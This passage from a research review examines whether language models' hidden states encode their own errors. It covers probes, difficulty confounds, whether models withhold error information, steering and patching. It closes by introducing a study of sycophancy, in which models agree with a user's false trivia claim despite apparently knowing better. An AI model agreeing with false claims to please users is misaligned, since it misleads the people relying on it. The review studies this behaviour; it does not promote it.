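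Models' predictions of their own success also seem to be mostly shared across models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". If these answers reflected each model's own abilities, a model that said it could answer a question should succeed more often than one that said it could not. The correlation between these disagreements and actual differences in success was tiny (0.037 on a general-knowledge benchmark), and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy.

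A correlation survived this control only in mathematics, but there the models trained to reason were often solving the problem while deciding whether they could solve it, and then reporting how the attempt had gone. In a related test, GPT-4o judged 20 times whether it could solve each mathematics problem. The average judgement of all the models predicted GPT-4o's success better than its own judgements did, with an AUROC of 0.742 compared with 0.630.

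This evidence concerns confidence stated before an attempt, and hidden states may contain more information. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured how much hidden states improve predictions of correctness based on a question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own set of factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. On two public ones, Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states added 21 to 25 points, several times as much as Qwen's on one set and about twice as much on the other. The Llama probe kept about 81% of its margin over a trivial guess when Kazei moved it between datasets.

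A possible reason, according to Kazei, is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the published descriptions of the Qwen and Gemma models include nothing similar. This training may have made Llama represent the limits of its knowledge more clearly. But Kazei's baselines used word counts and other simple features, while Ashuach and colleagues compared hidden states with those of other language models. A capable model could recognise that a fact is obscure even when word counts would not show it, so part of Llama's large margin may come from general knowledge about which facts are obscure. Kazei's probes also run before the first token of the answer, so their signal is still a property of the question.

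### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for every kind of question difficulty, including difficulty specific to the model. Yuan and colleagues had models solve 50 problems five times each and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. The last column converts d to an AUROC, assuming that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

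| Model | Problems with both right and wrong solutions | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper's text reports a range of 0.55 to 0.83 and significantly higher scores for wrong solutions, but its table has no value above 0.69 and includes the 0.13. For the DeepSeek model, wrong solutions scored lower, though with so few problems this could easily be chance (p = 0.447). The results suggest that in some models the probes detect something about the attempt itself. But for the 3B model, an AUROC of 0.65 is far below the 0.95 between problems.

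In a more practical test of the same thing, the researchers generated up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. With 12 solutions from the 3B model, the selected solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random one and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems, so a probe that reliably separated right from wrong solutions would have come much closer to 88%. For the 7B model, the selected solution was right slightly less often than a random one (70% against 72%).

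Orgad and colleagues had more success using a probe to choose among 30 answers to each factual question. Recognising the right name among several may be easier than telling a sound solution from a flawed one.

The strongest within-question result for unfinished reasoning comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Jan Kirin studied Ouro, a model that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin trained a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Kirin then formed 73 pairs of attempts from 43 held-out questions, with one right and one wrong attempt at the same question in each pair. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), which the difficulty of the question cannot explain because it is the same for both attempts.

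However, the probe probably detected that the model was about to answer hastily, rather than an error. In most of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. The haste was also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word counts ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly.

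The result has not yet been reproduced in other settings. Kirin's probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic puzzles with a related Ouro model. Both intervals include the chance level of 50%. The related model had often written little reasoning by the point where the probe was applied, so the second test may not have been fair.

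*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tries to control for difficulty without repeating questions. It groups questions by how many of three other models solved them, then compares right and wrong attempts only within each group. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over four models and nine benchmarks. The grouping removes much of the difficulty that models share. But questions in the same group could still differ greatly in how hard they are for the model being tested, so some of the 0.74 may reflect what each model happens to know.

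Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, designed their test to control for difficulty. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 600 sets of premises, each once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion corrupted by a single change. Any score that depended only on the premises would therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The model answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases, but a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. On 73 corrupted conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones, the probe still reached about 0.90.

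Difficulty doesn't explain everything that probes can detect. But this model was checking conclusions supplied by someone else, and much of the information was already in the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which separated the conclusions at 0.89. When models wrote their own answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text predicted errors at least as well as probes did. Detection was also much weaker on a task with no clues in the wording, checking where an ant would end up after a series of moves. The probe reached 0.70 for short paths and 0.58 for long ones.

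### Locating the step that goes wrong

Researchers can also test whether a probe detects more than difficulty by checking if it identifies where a solution fails, since the question is the same at every step. Subhnil and colleagues did this with long mathematical solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To label the steps, they stopped each wrong solution at many points and had the model continue from each one, usually 8 or 16 times. The decisive step is the first one after which the continuations' success rate stays at or below 10%.

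They compared the probes with a rule that always chooses a step at the same relative position. For example, a rule set to 70% would pick step 14 in a solution with steps numbered 0 to 20. Decisive steps tend to come late, so this works fairly well. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the decisive one in 46.9% of solutions. A probe trained specifically to find the decisive step came that close in 46.3% on average, and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

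Averaging five of these probes produced an advantage of 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but only with one of two training schemes. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the success rate at each step. It reached at most 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

The test has weaknesses that could hide a real signal. With so few continuations per step, the labels are noisy, and nobody knows how well a perfect detector would score against them. The researchers also saved some hidden states from slightly too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the state they used for the final step came from an earlier step.

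Detecting whether a solution contained any error was easier for the probe, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. When the researchers removed the part of the probe's score that was predictable from five variables, including length, answer format and difficulty, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. So some of the signal remains after a direct control for difficulty, though the control removes only the difficulty that the variables capture.

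The kinds of error the probe missed are harder to reconcile with the difficulty explanation. A probe that detects difficulty should most reliably flag wrong solutions to problems that the 8B model never or almost never solved, even when it started from the beginning. This probe rated 80% of those solutions as probably correct. It did best on the wrong solutions that were closest to success, missing 47% of those where the model could still have reached the right answer from every point the researchers tested. It missed 81% of the solutions that one decisive step had ruined.

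## The case that the signal is the model's own verdict, right or wrong

A probe that misses most errors on the hardest problems may be detecting how acceptable the model finds its own solution, and a model can find a solution acceptable even when the problem is beyond its ability. Lu argues that such a probe may have learned to identify the answers the model endorses, so its score would match the verdict the model would give if asked. Villuri and colleagues add that when a probe contradicts a model's answer, the model has often just set its threshold between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. If both are right, models withhold little about their errors.

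### Right but rejected, wrong but endorsed

Lu sorts answers by whether they are correct and by whether the model calls them correct when asked:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A probe that detects correctness would give high scores to A and B, while one that detects self-judgement would give high scores to A and C. Both would rank A above D, so comparing those two cells cannot distinguish the probes. They would rank B and C, the conflict cells, in opposite orders. If a model accepts 197 as the product of 14 and 14, for example, that answer belongs in C because it is wrong but the model judges it to be right.

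To find conflicts, Lu had four models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters) answer mathematics problems and name the actors who played particular film characters. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model to judge both. Lu kept a pair only if the model was fairly sure of both verdicts, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Because the answers were paired, a question's difficulty could not affect the average difference between right and wrong answers.

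Gemma leaned towards "Yes", but not all the models did. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right mathematics answers and 75% of its wrong ones, while Llama endorsed only 33% of its right answers about actors and 11% of its wrong ones. Both sets of rates give a d′ of about 0.8, so the two models were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones in these samples. Their thresholds were very different, with c about −1.1 for Qwen and +0.8 for Llama.

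Instead of training a logistic regression, Lu compared average hidden states. If μ_A is the average hidden state of the answers in cell A, and so on, the three directions are:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_truth = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

Each direction scores hidden states in the same way as a probe's weights. W_meta compares endorsed with rejected answers of the same correctness. W_truth compares right with wrong answers that received the same verdict. W_mix is the sum of the two, so it combines correctness with self-judgement. The average score it gives to C minus the average it gives to B is:

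(μ_C − μ_B) · W_mix = ‖W_meta‖² − ‖W_truth‖²

Here ‖W‖ is the length of a direction. Therefore, whenever self-judgement shifts the hidden states more than correctness does, wrong answers that the model endorses get the higher average score from W_mix on the data used to build it.

### How correctness directions rank the conflicts

Lu built these directions on one task and tested them on the conflict cells of the other. Lu also tested a direction computed without self-judgement, by subtracting the average wrong answer from the average right one. Of the four, this is the closest to an ordinary correctness probe. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers.

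| Model | Built on → tested on | Correctness only: C above B | W_meta: C above B | W_truth: B above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
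| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In all eight tests, the correctness-only direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Such a probe would usually score the endorsed 197 above a right answer that the model rejects. Even W_truth, which Lu constructed to exclude self-judgement, did the same. The pattern remained when Lu controlled for the length and log-probability of the answers. It also appeared on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though there Lu supplied the answers for the models to judge.

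Despite these results, the directions may still contain information about correctness. Suppose a model has a single graded signal that averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that it endorses an answer when the signal is above 0. The signal would rank a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. But every answer in C would have a positive signal and every answer in B a negative one, so the signal would be wrong on every conflict. Comparing only answers with the same verdict would not remove this signal. Among endorsed answers, the right ones would average about 1.29 and the wrong ones 0.53, so W_truth would end up measuring the same signal.

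Lu's analysis of all four cells fits this picture. Among answers to the same question, and after accounting for self-judgement, right answers tended to score higher on W_truth in all eight tests, but self-judgement had an effect two to four times as large. So the transferred directions carry information about correctness, but that information mostly agrees with the model's verdict, and a hidden objection to an error the model endorsed would have to disagree with it.

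The one exception came when Lu built and tested W_truth on Llama's mathematics answers alone. It ranked correct answers that Llama had rejected above wrong answers that Llama had endorsed 69% of the time. This would be expected if the hidden states contained a correct assessment that Llama's verdict did not reflect. However, the two groups of answers differed in length by 1.2 standard deviations, and Lu reports length-matched results only for tests across tasks. In the other seven tests within a single task, W_truth scored below chance.

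The sample includes only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only fairly confident verdicts, which left 362 of the 5,549 mathematics questions for OLMo. Because of this selection, the result can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. Differences between averages are also a simple kind of probe, and one trained on a particular task might find information about correctness that these directions miss.

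### A threshold in the wrong place

Lu counted a verdict as "Yes" or "No", which discards most of the information in its probability. Villuri and colleagues studied the probability itself in the test where Qwen3-0.6B accepted all 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid. They used the margin between the two possible answers:

m = ln[P(YES) / P(NO)]

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above 0. All 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so it answered "YES" every time. The margins still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, but this information did not affect the answers.

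The researchers then replaced the threshold of 0 with a fitted one. They chose it on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The best threshold was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if "YES" is at least about 19 times as probable as "NO". Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, because half the conclusions were valid.

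If the margins follow two normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of at most about 80%, so the new threshold achieved nearly all the accuracy possible from the margin alone. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, about 40 percentage points more often than the model's answers. The new threshold accounts for 31 of those points, and someone with access only to these two probabilities could not recover the other 9.

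Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC of the margin hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The wording of the question also moved the margins. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

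Larger models had less need of a new threshold:

| Model | Accuracy choosing between "YES" and "NO" | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe still did slightly better than the margin. When the 4B model answered freely, it got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe judged 52 of them (63%) correctly. But the probe was only slightly more accurate than the model across all conclusions, at 95.0% compared with 93.2%, so it must also have made about 30 errors on conclusions the model got right.

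The 0.6B model already leaned towards "YES" before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so training it to please users did not create that leaning. The 4B model did not lean towards "YES" before this training.

As with planted errors, these models were judging text that someone else supplied. A model may find its own invalid conclusions more convincing, in which case the margin would not indicate the error. Some of the invalid conclusions were also implausible on their own, and a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed.

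### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance:

| Explanation | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | A better threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Access to the hidden states |
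| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None of these |

"Concealed" does not imply any intention to hide something. It means only that the hidden states contain information that the output probabilities do not.

To check that their method wouldn't detect a verdict where the model had none, they used the task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model says whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no verdict to recover.

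On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The margin therefore captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than four-fifths in the logic task. This makes the result nearer to concealment, although Villuri and colleagues describe it as a smaller version of the logic result. The concealed information was weak, since the probe ranked three pairs in ten incorrectly, but a new threshold would not have recovered most of it.

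### Answers that run backwards

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that a misplaced threshold cannot explain every gap between probes and answers, because it can make a judge say "yes" too often but cannot make the judge's evidence point the wrong way. Models from six families judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. On newspaper texts, probes reached a median d′ of 2.66, while Qwen3-8B's own preference for "AI" over "human" had a d′ of −1.01. This means that, given a random human text and a random AI text, the model's preference for "AI" would be stronger for the human one about 76% of the time.

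The models may still have had no verdict other than the one they gave. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes could have learned differences in wording that the models did not use as signs of AI writing. Those differences also varied between kinds of text. For the Gemma and Qwen models, probes trained on newspaper texts ranked chat messages in the wrong order. A model that applied one fixed standard for AI writing could likewise be right about one kind of text and wrong about another.

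Laubrock found a clearer failure with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes detected whether these statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models, which had not yet had assistant training, made poor use of that information in their answers. Their answers improved after assistant training. Before that training, these models represented whether the statements were true but did not express it, though the statements were again supplied to the models and were not their own errors.

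Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal when they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters. With one ordering of the letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards. The model seems to have judged the conclusions well but attached the wrong letter to each verdict. Reversing the letters would have corrected this, but moving the threshold could not.

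A pilot test by Laubrock on much larger models fits the threshold account better. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages, some of which it had written, it labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI under any of five prompts. Its confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt.

### Errors that look like knowledge

If probes detect the model's verdict, they should do worst when the model is confidently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats on every attempt. They took the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers to the same question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. For example, a model might always name aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. Many web pages contain this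 mistake, so the model may have learned it from them.

The researchers trained and tested detectors on equal numbers of repeated and varying errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
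| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The science probe combined with one on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Checking whether answers agree was bound to miss errors that the model repeats every time. The probes' decline is more informative because it suggests that the hidden states contain less evidence against consistent errors. These errors are closer to what psychologists call mistakes than to slips, and the model may have no better answer to compare them with.

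The probe still did better than P(True) on repeated errors, but this may not show that it detects more than the model's verdict. When a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, there are no correct answers to compare it with, so all of the probe's success on these errors comes from comparing different questions. Some of that success may reflect how obscure the questions are.

In the last row of the table, a second model read Llama's answers, and the researchers combined a probe on the second model's hidden states with Llama's own. The improvement makes sense if the second model had knowledge that Llama lacked. Models often make different repeated errors. Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors against five other models, and none shared more than 29% of them on either of two datasets. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated ones stayed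 about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors make up a growing share of the total as models improve.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why some errors are hard to detect. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly write that he studied there. The same association may lead it to write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. In both cases the model is recalling something it learned about Obama. If it knows nothing about a person and guesses "Portland", its hidden states look different from those in the Obama examples because it had little to recall.

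The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the route that carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking this route changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from right answers no better than guessing (0.49). Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because they were selected for depending on the subject as right answers do. But the two also responded alike when the researchers corrupted other parts of the model's processing.

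Associated errors, which probes miss, made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall but about 29% of its errors on the best-known subjects, which people are likely to ask about.

The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this type, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the model to judge its answers, so they did not test whether its verdict and the probe would fail on the same errors. But a verdict that depended on whether the model had recalled something would fail on the same errors as the probe.

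A model's answers can therefore agree with its later evaluations and still be wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measures whether ten frontier models apply 491 concepts the same way when writing an output as when evaluating it. The more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical test. Ten models are too few to show that consistency is the cause, but a model that checks its work using the same misunderstanding that produced its errors would probably approve them.

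### Human thresholds and evidence of concealment

The threshold result is an extreme version of a problem in studies of human error, where people with a strict threshold don't report errors they faintly noticed. People adjust their thresholds when incentives change, and language models adjust theirs to what the prompt tells them. Laubrock told models in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77, from the first prompt to the second. Base models shifted by less than this, and most models with assistant training shifted by more. But the threshold of Villuri and colleagues' small model also changed with the wording of the question, so it was hardly a considered standard of evidence.

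The claim that little is withheld holds only for a developer who can read the output probabilities, because a user sees only the "YES".

To show real concealment, researchers would first have to ask the model directly about its own answer, in several wordings, and find that no threshold on the margin separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A probe would then have to separate them among attempts at the same question. On Lu's conflict cells, the probe would have to rank right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed, preferably on a task the probe was not trained on. A classifier given only the text would have to be unable to do the same.

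Goel and colleagues' near-perfect detection of planted errors does not establish concealment. The errors were not the models' own, and a general confidence rating is a weaker test than asking about the corrupted step and measuring the probability of "No". Llama's mathematics answers come closer, because the errors were its own and the probe contradicted its verdict. To count as concealment, that result would have to hold after controlling for answer length, and the probe would have to detect errors better than both Llama's "Yes" or "No" and the probability behind it.

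## Whether the error signal affects what the model does

Even a signal that met all of these conditions might have no effect on the model's behaviour, because the later layers weight the hidden state differently from the probe. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, and the later layers use the second to choose the next word and ignore the first. If the first number is usually lower for wrong answers, a probe can use it to predict errors, but changing it would not change the output.

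One way to test for an effect is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is often the average hidden state for examples with some property minus the average for examples without it, and α sets the strength. If the output shifts as expected, the model can respond to that direction. But a large α can push the hidden state far outside its normal range, and the change in output may then have little to do with how the model ordinarily behaves.

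Activation patching takes three runs. Researchers save the hidden states from a run in which the model behaves as they want, then run the model on an altered prompt that changes the output. They repeat the second run, replacing one hidden state with the corresponding saved one. If the original behaviour returns, the saved state contains enough information to produce it.

Ablation removes information by setting part of the model to zero or replacing it with an average over many examples. If the behaviour persists, the model may not have used that information, or it may have had another copy.

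### Attempts to improve answers

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve the mathematics answers of two Qwen2.5 models. In the first, they steered each model away from the error direction as it wrote:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

The vector ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 exactly removes the hidden state's component along ŵ, while setting it to 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56% at moderate values of α and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8.

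Their second method, which used the probe to choose among several solutions, never did better than taking the most common answer. Asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even asking them to revise only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point.

Neither of these tests shows whether the model uses the signal, because the researchers applied the probe from outside. The revision result mainly shows that these models are poor at fixing their mistakes, since even a perfect error detector would have gained only 1 point.

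The fourth test used problems that a model solved only some of the time. The researchers inserted hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt, either replacing the attempt's own states or blending with them. They also tried subtracting the error direction.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
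| Blended, 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blended, 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues treat the collapse to 0% as their best evidence that the signal is only a readout of how well the computation is going, but the model would have collapsed in this way whether or not it used the error signal. A hidden state contains much more than that signal, including information about the numbers in the problem and what the model has just written, so a blend of states from two different solutions may match neither. Replacing the states entirely did less damage to the 3B model than blending them half and half, which suggests that the mixing itself was harmful.

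Subtracting the error direction is a more specific test, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This result conflicts with the claim that the direction has no causal role, but it is weak evidence that it has one, because the sample may be very small. All the 7B percentages in the table match fractions of 15, so the model may have solved seven problems instead of five.

A larger limitation is that all four tests measured only whether the final answers were right. An error signal could make a model hedge, recheck a step or lower its stated confidence without making it better at mathematics.

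A broader search in a much smaller model also failed to improve answers. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to play a number game. The model has to combine six given numbers to reach a target such as 425, and it can write "BACK" to abandon a line of play. The researchers could calculate exactly whether the target was still reachable after each move, so they could label the steps without relying on the final answer.

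Their probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. They then tried steering the model with the probes' weights, differences between averages, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of these directions consistently improved the model's play. The result shows that a signal can be easy to decode but of little use for steering, though a model this small may not represent correctness as a large language model does.

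### Acting on planted errors

Goel and colleagues used their probe to monitor chains of arithmetic with planted errors. When it flagged an error, they told the model to recheck, had it redo the previous step, or sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score.

The breakdown by error type for Qwen2.5-3B used 65 chains. The instruction to recheck changed no outcomes. Redoing the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but spoiled 16 right ones. Choosing among four continuations corrected 4 and spoiled 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method corrected 4 answers and spoiled none. If corrections and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the result is promising but far from established. Some of the benefit may also come from sampling again rather than from the probe's choice.

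After the models redid the corrupted step, the probe fired on only 32% to 39% of the chains, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction their probe detects is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But removing every planted error would have restored little accuracy, because the models failed on most of the clean problems too, and planting an error lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. The researchers say they have shown only that the signal can be decoded, and that a causal claim would require changing the hidden states directly.

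### Restoring a model's ability to check its answers

Kumaran and colleagues changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B directly and measured how well it distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They gave the model its own answers to 1,000 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Its sensitivity (d′) in this sample was 1.17. When they replaced the input for each answer token with an average, which kept the question but removed the information about which answer the model had given, sensitivity fell to 0.09.

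Next, they kept the answer corrupted but restored one hidden state at a time from the normal run. Restoring the state at the line break after the answer, at layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89. The share of the lost sensitivity that this recovered is:

(0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 0.74

Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15, or the last token of the prompt at layer 35, recovered all of it. The information seems to move from the answer to the line break, and then to where the model gives its verdict. Restoring the token right after the line break, or a position a little later in the prompt, had no effect at any layer. Yet probes could predict the verdict from both of these positions, which is direct evidence that a model need not use the information a probe can decode.

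Ablating the line break alone changed d′ by no more than 0.062 at any layer, apparently because the last answer token carries much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating that token alone lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both lowered it to 0.31, so the line break did make a difference once the last answer token was ablated.

The restored state might only give later layers the answer, which they then evaluate. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last answer token, which carries the answer itself, and regard the line break as a cleaner test. But the line break comes after the whole answer, so its hidden state can also contain a copy of the answer. A probe at the same position and layer supports their interpretation, because it closely predicts the strength of the verdict. In their earlier work on stated confidence, steering at the last answer token changed the rating,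 while steering at the first answer token or just before the answer did not. The rating therefore seems to depend on an evaluation of the complete answer.

The main results held in Qwen 2.5 7B, where restoring the line break recovered about 70% of the loss. But corrupting the answer lowered Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of its sensitivity remained without information about which answer it was judging. The researchers suggest that the model can use the question alone to gauge difficulty and reject answers to hard questions more often. At least in this model, some of the apparent answer-checking is a judgement about the question.

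On its second attempt, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. However, the prompt for that attempt included the verdict, so Gemma could have changed its answer because it read its own "N".

### A check that runs too early

A model can also compute the information it needs to find an error but fail to use it for checking. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) to label short solutions to addition problems as valid or invalid. Some solutions contradicted themselves, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models detected many of these, with average accuracy ranging from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for a version of it trained on mathematics.

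All four models had great difficulty when the solution repeated the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%. Yet every model predicted the correct sum when it had to complete the equation itself.

The researchers traced the models' verdicts to attention heads they call consistency heads. Attention heads are small units, many in each layer, that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The consistency heads respond to whether the digits in the equation match those in the final answer, so they can't detect an error that appears in both places. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with those from a self-contradictory solution, Qwen2.5-1.5B began to reject solutions with a repeated error.

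The heads operate in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could decode the correct sum only from higher ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the result to layer 1 at the second digit. This gave the check access to the correct sum, which the model otherwise computed too late. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on the self-contradictory solutions.

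A result computed in a high layer normally reaches the lower layers only after the model writes it as text. A model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" can then compare that line with the proposed solution. This may be one reason reworking a problem can reveal an error that an immediate verdict misses. The experiment used errors that the researchers planted in sums of two single-digit numbers, so it is unclear how often timing explains why larger models endorse their own errors.

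### Agreeing with a user's false claim

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tests sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In its prompts, a user states a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The wrong claim comes from the user instead of the model, and the model has a reason to let it pass.

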